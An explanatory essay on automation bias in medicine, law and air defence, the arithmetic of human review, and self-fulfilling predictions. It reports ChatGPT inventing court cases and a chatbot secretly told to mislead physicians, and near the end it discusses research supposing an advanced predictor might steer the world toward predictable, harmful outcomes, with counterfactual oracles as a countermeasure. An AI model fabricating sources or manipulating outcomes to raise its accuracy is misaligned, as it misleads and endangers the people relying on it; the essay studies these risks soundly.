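A user who agrees with a system has not necessarily relied on it, because they might have reached the same answer unaided. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions before seeing a language model's answer. Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the model's correct one in 64.3% of cases, and those who started with the right answer gave it up in 35.4% of the cases where the model was wrong.

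Following wrong advice can be reasonable. Suppose software is right 95% of the time, a junior doctor is right 70% of the time on the same cases, and the doctor cannot tell which of the software's answers are wrong. The doctor will make the fewest mistakes by following every answer, even though about 5% of them will be wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. For example, a doctor might see that a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low but send the patient home because the software rated them "low risk". A doctor who never looks at the blood pressure may just be inattentive, and might have missed it without any software. Automation bias and inattention are hard to separate in practice because software changes what people look at. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research in aviation,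 medicine and the military attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention, according to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

The clearest way to measure the effect of advice is to have people judge the same cases with and without it. Some studies use a looser standard. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake without the AI.

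People also ignore good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion and lists it alongside automation bias. In the Oxford trial, many people got a correct suggestion from the chatbot but left it out of their final answer.

Habitually dismissing alarms is an understandable form of this error. At Michigan, only 12% of the alarms from the first Epic sepsis model were for patients who had sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alarm would have been right 88% of the time but would have missed every patient the model caught. The model also missed most cases of sepsis, so the same nurse could overtrust it by assuming that a patient with no alarm was safe.

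### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

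| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion, so part of each drop may come from the help that right suggestions gave. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, much more often than a hospital would accept from a real product, and radiologists might be less alert with a system that almost never erred.

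*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, in brain scans from 20 cases, once with AI and once without. In some cases the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 after seeing the false mark. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both ways. Experience therefore protected these readers completely and the mammogram readers only in part, but 30 readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune.

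In both experiments the wrong suggestions followed no particular pattern. A biased model repeats the same kind of mistake, which might make it easier to catch. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 US hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Sometimes they saw predictions from a standard model, and sometimes from one with a deliberate bias, such as predicting pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of chest X-rays with the regions that had influenced the model highlighted.

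| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The biased model lowered it about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Explanations should have exposed the bias, because they highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but they improved accuracy so little that the difference could be due to chance.

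Language models can offer arguments, and in some cases cited sources, rather than just a rating or a highlighted picture. Barrit and colleagues secretly instructed a chatbot to mislead physicians. Chanda and colleagues instead studied mistakes that their system, CORA, made without being told to. CORA searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answered each question with links to its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

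| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to CORA's answer when it was right | Gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Citations that seemed to support the advice made physicians much more willing to follow it when it was right, but increased their willingness to follow wrong advice even more. The physicians followed right advice 26 percentage points more often than wrong advice without apparent support, but only 12 points more often with it.

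However, the researchers did not randomly assign how well the sources appeared to support each answer. Wrong answers with convincing sources may have come from harder questions, on which physicians would have been less sure anyway. The most worrying figure also rests on only 23 decisions, and the physicians were answering medical benchmark questions rather than treating patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language-model advice also use written cases rather than live conversations with patients.

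### Invented cases in court

Court records provide plenty of evidence from real work, because anyone can check the cases a lawyer cites. In June 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, described in *Mata v. Avianca* how two lawyers had come to cite court decisions that did not exist. Their client was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply, and it made up several decisions.

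Schwartz looked for the full text of one of the cases ChatGPT had given him, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and relied on the case even though he could not find it. He told the court he had assumed that it was unpublished or hard to access, and "just never thought it could be made up". A failed search is strong evidence that a published case does not exist, so this is close to a textbook example of automation bias. ChatGPT's excerpt contained further clues. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and it began as a lawsuit over one man's death but turned into another man's complaint about being refused a seat on a plane.

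A second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the document because Schwartz could not practice in that court. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and had no view about ChatGPT, so the second check failed through inattention and trust in a person. Avianca's lawyers, who had a strong incentive to look for mistakes, reported two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases.

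The two lawyers kept defending the cases after Avianca and the court had questioned them, which misplaced trust does not fully explain. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

The publicity did not stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). By Vaquill's count, US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to October. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 cases worldwide involved licensed lawyers. Most of the others involve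 people representing themselves.

These numbers do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers have written with AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. Some of the increase must come from wider use of AI, and some may come from courts checking more carefully. The database also includes a few decisions where AI use was only alleged. Still, it shows that hundreds of trained professionals failed to make a check that takes minutes and is often free, even though they had a duty to verify what they file.

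The problem persists with specialist software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that look up real documents still gave invented or false information 17% to 33% of the time. Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 of the US entries involving lawyers named a product sold to the legal profession.

Some of the errors got past the officials deciding the case. Charlotin lists a Quebec arbitrator whose award a court annulled in April 2026 because it relied on nonexistent authorities. In England, a senior prosecutor relied on a nonexistent case when deciding to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done at 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that a chief prosecutor confirmed the decision to continue six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the mistake in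 October 2026, after prosecutors gave them the written record. The Guardian understands that the mistake came from an AI answer to an internet search. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the mistake had not changed the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the prosecution service had cited a fictitious case to that court before.

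### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The crew of a Patriot battery, an American air defense unit, may have a minute to decide whether to fire, while lawyers usually have days to check a citation. Patriot software classifies objects its radar detects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it ran largely automatically under the crew's supervision, so it was more than a decision-support system, but crews still had to judge whether its classifications were right.

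American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were enemy missiles and two were friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report. Three people were killed in the two aircraft.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which a Patriot battery shot down on March 22 as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British board of inquiry's findings. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an identification request but got no reply, probably because the equipment that should have automatically identified the aircraft as friendly had lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery's own communications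 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators could see little of the wider air traffic.

The board listed eight contributing factors. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world rather than only the ones Iraq had. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

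It is hard to say how far the crew overtrusted the system. They had almost no evidence against the classification, and the missing reply seemed to confirm it. They also followed their rules, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence. Given what they could see and the danger of waiting, it may have been reasonable to defer to the system and fire. The overtrust was mainly in the organization that had trained them. Hawley reports that earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never included this information.

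Eleven days after the first shooting, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time several people had a chance to catch the error. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command center, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet and also took it for a missile. Each group's report made the others more confident, and the command center ordered the launch.

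Three checks are much weaker when they share a cause of error. If each had independently had a 50% chance of catching the mistake, all three would have missed it only one time in eight. If the same radar data or software had made them all catch it or all miss it, they would have missed it half the time, as often as a single check.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also blamed poor identification equipment and weak links between air defense systems. It found that the Patriot's mostly automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war with 41,000 friendly flights and nine missile engagements. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 flights is a tiny error rate per flight, but because enemy missiles were rare, those two mistakes made up 18% of the targets that American units fired on. A crew that judged the software by its overall accuracy would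 have been far too confident in any particular warning.

The board recommended giving operators more control, and Hawley also called for much better training. Neither blamed the shootings solely on careless individuals. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise traces automation bias in general to technical design and organizations as well as users.

### The arithmetic of review

The Defense Science Board's remedy assumes that more human involvement will reduce errors. It can also add some, because a reviewer who overrules wrong answers will sometimes overrule right ones. Let e be the adviser's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and d the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

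final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

Suppose an adviser gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong (e = 5%). The reviewer catches half of the wrong answers (c = 50%), which leaves 25. But the reviewer also overturns 5% of the 950 right answers, which adds 47.5 new errors on average. The final error rate is 7.25%, higher than the adviser's 5%.

Review lowers the error rate only if the errors it removes, ec, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − e)d. This gives the condition

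d < ce / (1 − e)

This condition is equivalent to c/d > (1 − e)/e. The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to overturn a wrong answer than a right one, so it measures the judgment that an overtrusting reviewer lacks.

| Adviser's error rate | Highest tolerable d if c is 50% | Lowest tolerable ratio of c to d |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 4 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 9 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 19 |
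| 1% | 0.5% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 999 |

As advisers improve, reviewers must become much better at telling wrong answers from right ones to reduce errors further. A reviewer who is ten times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one would reduce errors if the adviser is wrong 10% of the time, but would add errors if it is wrong 5% of the time.

The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues were less accurate with CORA's advice than CORA was alone. The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those 92 cases, so c was about 34%. They reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, so d was about 10%. To improve on CORA, they needed a d below 4.8%. They were wrong 29.2% of the time when working alone and 17.4% of the time with CORA, but would have been wrong only 12.5% of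 the time if they had always followed its advice.

The mammogram experiment allows a rougher version of the calculation. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the very experienced radiologists' ratings imply a final error rate of about 29%, so their review barely helped. For inexperienced radiologists the figure is about 38%. They were almost exactly as likely to reject a right suggestion as to correct a wrong one. (Radiologists often disagree about BI-RADS ratings, so some of the apparent errors are ordinary differences of opinion.)

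*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in a review of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed more gains. The combination did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The formula predicts this if reviewers' judgment stays about the same while e falls.

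Later trials with language models have not clearly produced different results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 helped physicians manage patients' care, and a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses. Physicians with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either trial.

The formula counts every caught error as corrected, though a reviewer who notices a mistake may replace it with another. It also weights all errors equally. If an uncaught error does 20 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned answer, the limit on d rises from 2.6% to about 53% for an adviser that errs 5% of the time and a reviewer who catches half of its errors. Human review can therefore be well worth using to prevent rare disasters even when it increases the total number of mistakes. In such a case the reviewer should readily reject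 the advice, provided that a wrong rejection does little harm. That condition did not hold for a Patriot crew, because holding fire on a real missile could have killed them.

c and d may also change as the adviser improves, although the formula holds them fixed. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests language models on questions that doctors sent to specialists, warns that accurate models can make errors harder to catch because users stop expecting them. Suppose an adviser's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and its reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches 10% of errors instead of 50%. Uncaught errors per 1,000 answers still fall from 25 to 9, so users are safer overall even though they trust the adviser too much. But the reviewer now misses 90% of errors, so the human check offers little protection against a catastrophic one.

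### Remedies for overtrust

Showing people the reasons for the advice has been a disappointing remedy. In Jabbour's study, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction, but that further gain could be due to chance.

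An explanation helps people catch errors only if checking it is easier than answering the question from scratch. Otherwise it mainly makes the software seem competent, and it can do that as well for a wrong answer as for a right one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its answers become harder to verify. This is also a problem for the US exemption for decision-support software, which relies on doctors being able to review the basis for a recommendation. The physicians using CORA could see that basis, and when it looked good they usually gave up right answers for wrong ones.

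Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. This prevents the advice from shaping their first impression and makes any disagreement obvious. Chanda's physicians answered first and still gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases. They might have done worse if they had seen the advice first, but the study had no group that did. Everett's trial compared the two orders, and according to *AI Consilium*, doctors did better than with conventional resources whether they saw the AI's opinion first or second. Deciding first also takes time, and hospitals often buy software to save time.

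Training can help or harm, depending on what it teaches. Patriot crews drilled constantly, but the drills taught routines and trust in the system. The Defense Science Board wanted exercises with confusing situations and surprises. A hospital could do the same by occasionally inserting a known error into the software's advice, which would also let the hospital measure c. It would need a safeguard to stop staff from acting on the false advice.

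Warnings alone seem to do less. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that lawyers keep filing invented citations despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and courses on AI. The courses may still help, since there might have been more such filings without them. Skills can also fade once software takes over the work that maintained them. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

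A reliable display of uncertainty could do more, because reviewers could focus on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the adviser that gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 marks 100 answers as uncertain, including 30 of the 50 errors. A reviewer with the same c of 50% and d of 5% who checks only the marked answers would correct 15 errors and introduce an average of 3.5 new ones. The final error rate would be 3.85%, compared with 7.25% when the same person reviewed everything. Review helps in this case because 30% of the marked answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers.

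Present-day chatbots' own confidence ratings are a poor guide to whether their answers are right, as the psychiatric study showed. The sources in the CORA study were more informative. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. To improve on CORA's accuracy, a reviewer needs to be about twice as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one when the answers are unsupported, and 13 times as likely when they are supported. So a physician using CORA should have been quick to overrule unsupported answers and very reluctant to overrule supported ones, although this would still have let through the wrong answers that looked well supported.

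Software can also take over the parts of checking that people do badly. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider this for courts in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* The nonprofit Free Law Project already offers a tool that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its database. It flags any that it cannot find, whereas a person may get tired or assume that a missing case is unpublished.

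Such a tool confirms only that a case exists. Hicks describes research on AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that other courts had overturned. A commercial database can identify many of the overturned decisions, but only a lawyer who knows the client can spot a needless concession, which may appear in a well-written brief whose citations are all real.

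## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

A reviewer can learn that a prediction was wrong only if the outcome contradicts it. Sometimes it never does, because people act on the prediction in a way that makes it come true. If a hospital stops treating a patient because it predicts the patient will die, the death will seem to confirm the prediction even if treatment would have saved the patient.

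### Several answers that can all come true

A performative prediction is one that influences its own outcome. Some are self-fulfilling, which means they help to bring about the predicted outcome. Others are self-defeating, such as a warning that brings a doctor in time to prevent the predicted harm.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea a mathematical form. Let θ be a model and D(θ) the mix of cases that the world produces once people use that model. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the penalty for the model's error on a case z. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the resulting cases better:

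θ_stable = arg min E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average penalty when each model faces the cases that its own use produces:

θ_optimal = arg min E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Let g(q) be the true chance of an event after someone announces that its chance is q. A single forecast of q is stable, or self-consistent, if g(q) = q.

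More than one value of q can meet this condition. Suppose a bank's risk of failure is 20% as long as depositors don't panic. They ignore any forecast below 50%, but a forecast of 50% or more starts a run, which raises the risk to 99%. Forecasts of 20% and 99% would then each be accurate once published. Studying the bank's accounts more closely cannot settle which is correct, because that depends on which one the forecaster publishes.

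*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that jumps like this commonly arise when decision-makers compare a prediction with a cutoff. A cutoff can also make it impossible for any prediction to be correct once it is shown. Suppose a patient on the imaginary ward has a 60% risk of getting worse if no doctor comes and a 10% risk if one does, and the nurse calls a doctor whenever the screen shows 50% or more. Any number at or above the cutoff brings the doctor and makes the risk 10%, while any lower number keeps the doctor away and makes it 60%. Every number is therefore wrong once the nurse has seen it, although 60% is clearly the one to show.

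Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing between self-consistent answers. Under the squared penalty used earlier, forecasting a 20% chance that the bank fails gives an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while forecasting a 99% chance gives 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The 99% forecast is performatively optimal, even though it ruins the bank, because it makes the outcome nearly certain and so easier to predict.

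Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worry that an advanced predictor might make its predictions more accurate by steering towards predictable worlds, which are not generally good ones. They note that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". They find it plausible, but don't assume, that predictors will generally try to maximize their accuracy this way. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, trace the incentive to the system's set-up. If a system's reward depends on whether its answer proves correct, and the answer affects the world, the system can gain by influencing the world.

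Most of today's advisory software learns from fixed records and has no such incentive, but repeated retraining can still lead it to predictions that fit the outcomes they help produce. Each new version learns from cases that the last version influenced, until further retraining changes nothing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that developers often settle for a stable model because ordinary retraining can produce one and stability is easier to certify than optimality.

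A stable model can still be a bad one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed problems in which the only stable model is the least accurate one when each model is judged on the data that result from its own use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes a stable predictor as one that the data it induces cannot show to be suboptimal. This is weak evidence that the predictor is good, because the predictor helped to produce the data.

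### A harmful rule that improves the AUC

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how this could happen in a hospital. Their case is hypothetical, though they base it on realistic medical assumptions. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

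In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumors survive with radiotherapy and 30 survive without it. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumors, 70 survive either way. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model learned to forecast 50% survival for fast-growing tumors and 70% for slow-growing ones. Now the hospital treats only patients with a forecast above 60%.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only forecasts above 60% |
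|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| All survivors | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

To get the AUC here, we pair each survivor with each patient who died and count ties as half. Under the old policy there were 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. The survivor had the higher forecast in 70 × 50 = 3,500 of them, and 4,600 were ties:

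(3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600 ≈ 0.60

Under the new policy there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The survivor has the higher forecast in 70 × 70 = 4,900, and 4,200 are ties:

(4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000 = 0.70

Twenty more people died under the new policy, but the model became better at ranking patients. It had always ranked those with fast-growing tumors lower, and the policy widened the gap between them and the other patients.

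van Amsterdam and colleagues define both halves of the problem precisely. They call a model, together with its cutoff, self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it. They call it harmful to a group if that group's average outcome is worse than it was before. Their main result concerns a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now uses the model to treat one of two groups, while the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, a substantial set of models is both self-fulfilling and harmful.

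If the hospital treats the patients with better forecasts, and treatment never lowers anyone's chance of a good outcome, the model will be self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if the patients who lose the treatment would have benefited from it. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past patients, so even excellent results in external validation do not rule out harm.

Whether a change in AUC is good news depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

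| Whom the hospital treated before | Whom it treats now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with better forecasts | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with better forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with worse forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with worse forecasts | Harm | Benefit |

In the reverse of the tumor example, using the forecasts helps patients. Suppose a second hospital treats nobody at first and then gives radiotherapy to the patients with the worse forecasts, who have the fast-growing tumors. The number of survivors rises from 100 to 120, while the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. An administrator who judged the programs only by AUC would expand the first hospital's and cancel the second's.

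Calibration is better at revealing that something has changed. At the first hospital, the model forecasts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 30% of them now survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past patients stays calibrated in use only if, for every group, the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. This is because a forecast that matched a group's survival rate under the old policy still matches under the new one only if the rate has not changed. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

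That conclusion is slightly too strong if the treatment has side effects, because a model can then help patients without changing the outcome it predicts. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy only from the patients with slow-growing tumors, survival would have stayed at 120 and the forecasts would have remained calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided a pointless treatment.

If the hospital retrained the model, even calibration would no longer reveal the problem. After a year of the new policy, an updated model would correctly forecast 30% for fast-growing tumors and 70% for slow-growing ones. The hospital would keep giving radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumors, so the next year's records would match the forecasts again. This model is performatively stable, but the new records would not show that radiotherapy helps people with fast-growing tumors, because none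 of them would be getting it.

The theorem shows that such harm is possible, but not how often it occurs. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and real models use more than one yes-or-no fact. But in simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, some with AUC gains above 0.1. Doctors also use forecasts to guide treatment. The Manchester score, for instance, is meant to spare people with small cell lung cancer aggressive treatment when their outlook is poor, though this doesn't show that using the score has hurt anyone.

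### Withdrawal of care after cardiac arrest

In medicine, self-fulfilling predictions are best documented in coma after cardiac arrest, where the predictions come mostly from doctors' tests and not from software. Cardiac arrest cuts off the brain's oxygen supply, and many people remain unconscious after doctors restart their hearts. Doctors then examine reflexes, brain activity and blood markers to judge whether the patient is likely to recover. If the outlook is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. According to *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021), withdrawing treatment is the main cause of death in these patients after the first 24 hours.

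Some patients whose doctors withdraw treatment after a bad test result might have recovered with continued treatment, in which case the prediction changed the outcome. Others would have died or remained severely impaired anyway. The hospital's records look the same in both cases. Suppose 100 patients have a bad test result and five of them would have recovered with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, all 100 die, and the test appears to have been right every time.

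The hidden errors can then pass into new tests. Mertens and colleagues give the example of machine learning applied to continuous recordings of brain activity. Even if researchers hide the new system's predictions from the treating doctors, those doctors still act on the older tests, and the researchers judge the new system against the resulting deaths. In the invented example, researchers would count five errors against a better system that recognized the five patients who could recover.

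Testing these predictions properly would require doctors to keep treating patients they expect to do badly. That could leave some of them alive in a condition they would never have wanted, so doctors have good ethical reasons not to do it. This makes the false-positive rate, the share of patients with good outcomes whom a test marks as hopeless, very hard to measure.

In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and had no treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had good outcomes. Single tests would have misjudged some of them. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well had lost both their pupil and corneal reflexes. By the end of the second week,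 only 1 of 33 still lacked them. No patient with a good outcome had two or more bad signs within 14 days.

These results support waiting and combining tests, but they don't show that a third of the patients whose doctors withdrew treatment would have recovered. The study left out 39 such patients, and their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly. With zero errors among at most 33 people, the true false-positive rate could still be about 9%. Doctors and families knew the test results throughout, and doctors could still withdraw treatment after the fourth week, so Goetze and colleagues could not entirely exclude self-fulfilling predictions.

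Other evidence about careful practice is also reassuring. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that usually observed patients for at least seven days before withdrawing treatment. Some patients with poor findings stayed on treatment, and none of them had an unexpected late recovery during long-term follow-up.

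Less careful practice is more worrying. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that almost all deaths from brain injury followed withdrawal of care. Doctors had limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. The deaths and the decisions that led to them are well documented, but nobody can say which of these patients would have survived if the prediction had been different.

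### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is designed to address the incentive to make predictions come true. Someone asks the oracle for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's profit, and it gives an answer, o. A random process then determines what happens to the answer.

- Usually, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero, shut it down and only then read the answer.
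- Occasionally, they hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hidden case an erasure, E. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². Since only erased answers can earn anything, the oracle does best by reporting E(F given E), the value to expect if nobody reads the answer. Everitt and colleagues explain why this is safer. When people read the answer, the oracle gains nothing by influencing them, and when it could gain something, its answer reaches nobody.

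An example with companies shows what the design gives up. Suppose that publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. With no announcement, the profit is 6. If the oracle announces 6, the profit becomes

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The self-consistent forecast, x, solves

x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5

The counterfactual oracle forecasts a profit of 6, even though the profit will be 7.8 if people read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero for the answers nobody saw, but not for the published ones.

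Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an oracle describes the wrong world, since anyone who reads its answer knows that the answer was not hidden. This is a serious drawback for an investor who wants to know what the profit will be, but it can be an advantage when the answer serves as a warning. On the ward where no number was self-consistent, a counterfactual oracle would report the 60% risk that the patient faces if no doctor comes, which is what the nurse needs to know.

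In the tumor example, however, erasing some answers may not prevent the extra deaths. Suppose the hospital treats every patient who has no forecast, as it did before it bought the model. Patients whose answers are erased then get radiotherapy, so the oracle learns to report 50% for fast-growing tumors and 70% for slow-growing ones, the same forecasts as before. If the hospital applies its 60% cutoff, it withholds radiotherapy from the same patients and 20 more of them die. The oracle had no incentive to manipulate anyone, and its answers were correct for patients whose forecasts nobody read. The hospital caused the harm by using the forecasts to decide whom to treat.

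It would be more useful to ask for each patient's chance of survival with and without radiotherapy, which would estimate the effect of the choice rather than only predict the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that a counterfactual oracle can be used to find out whether a treatment works only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. In the erased cases, the hospital would have to give radiotherapy to some patients and withhold it from others, ideally at random. These cases would then form a small clinical trial, with the usual ethical problems.

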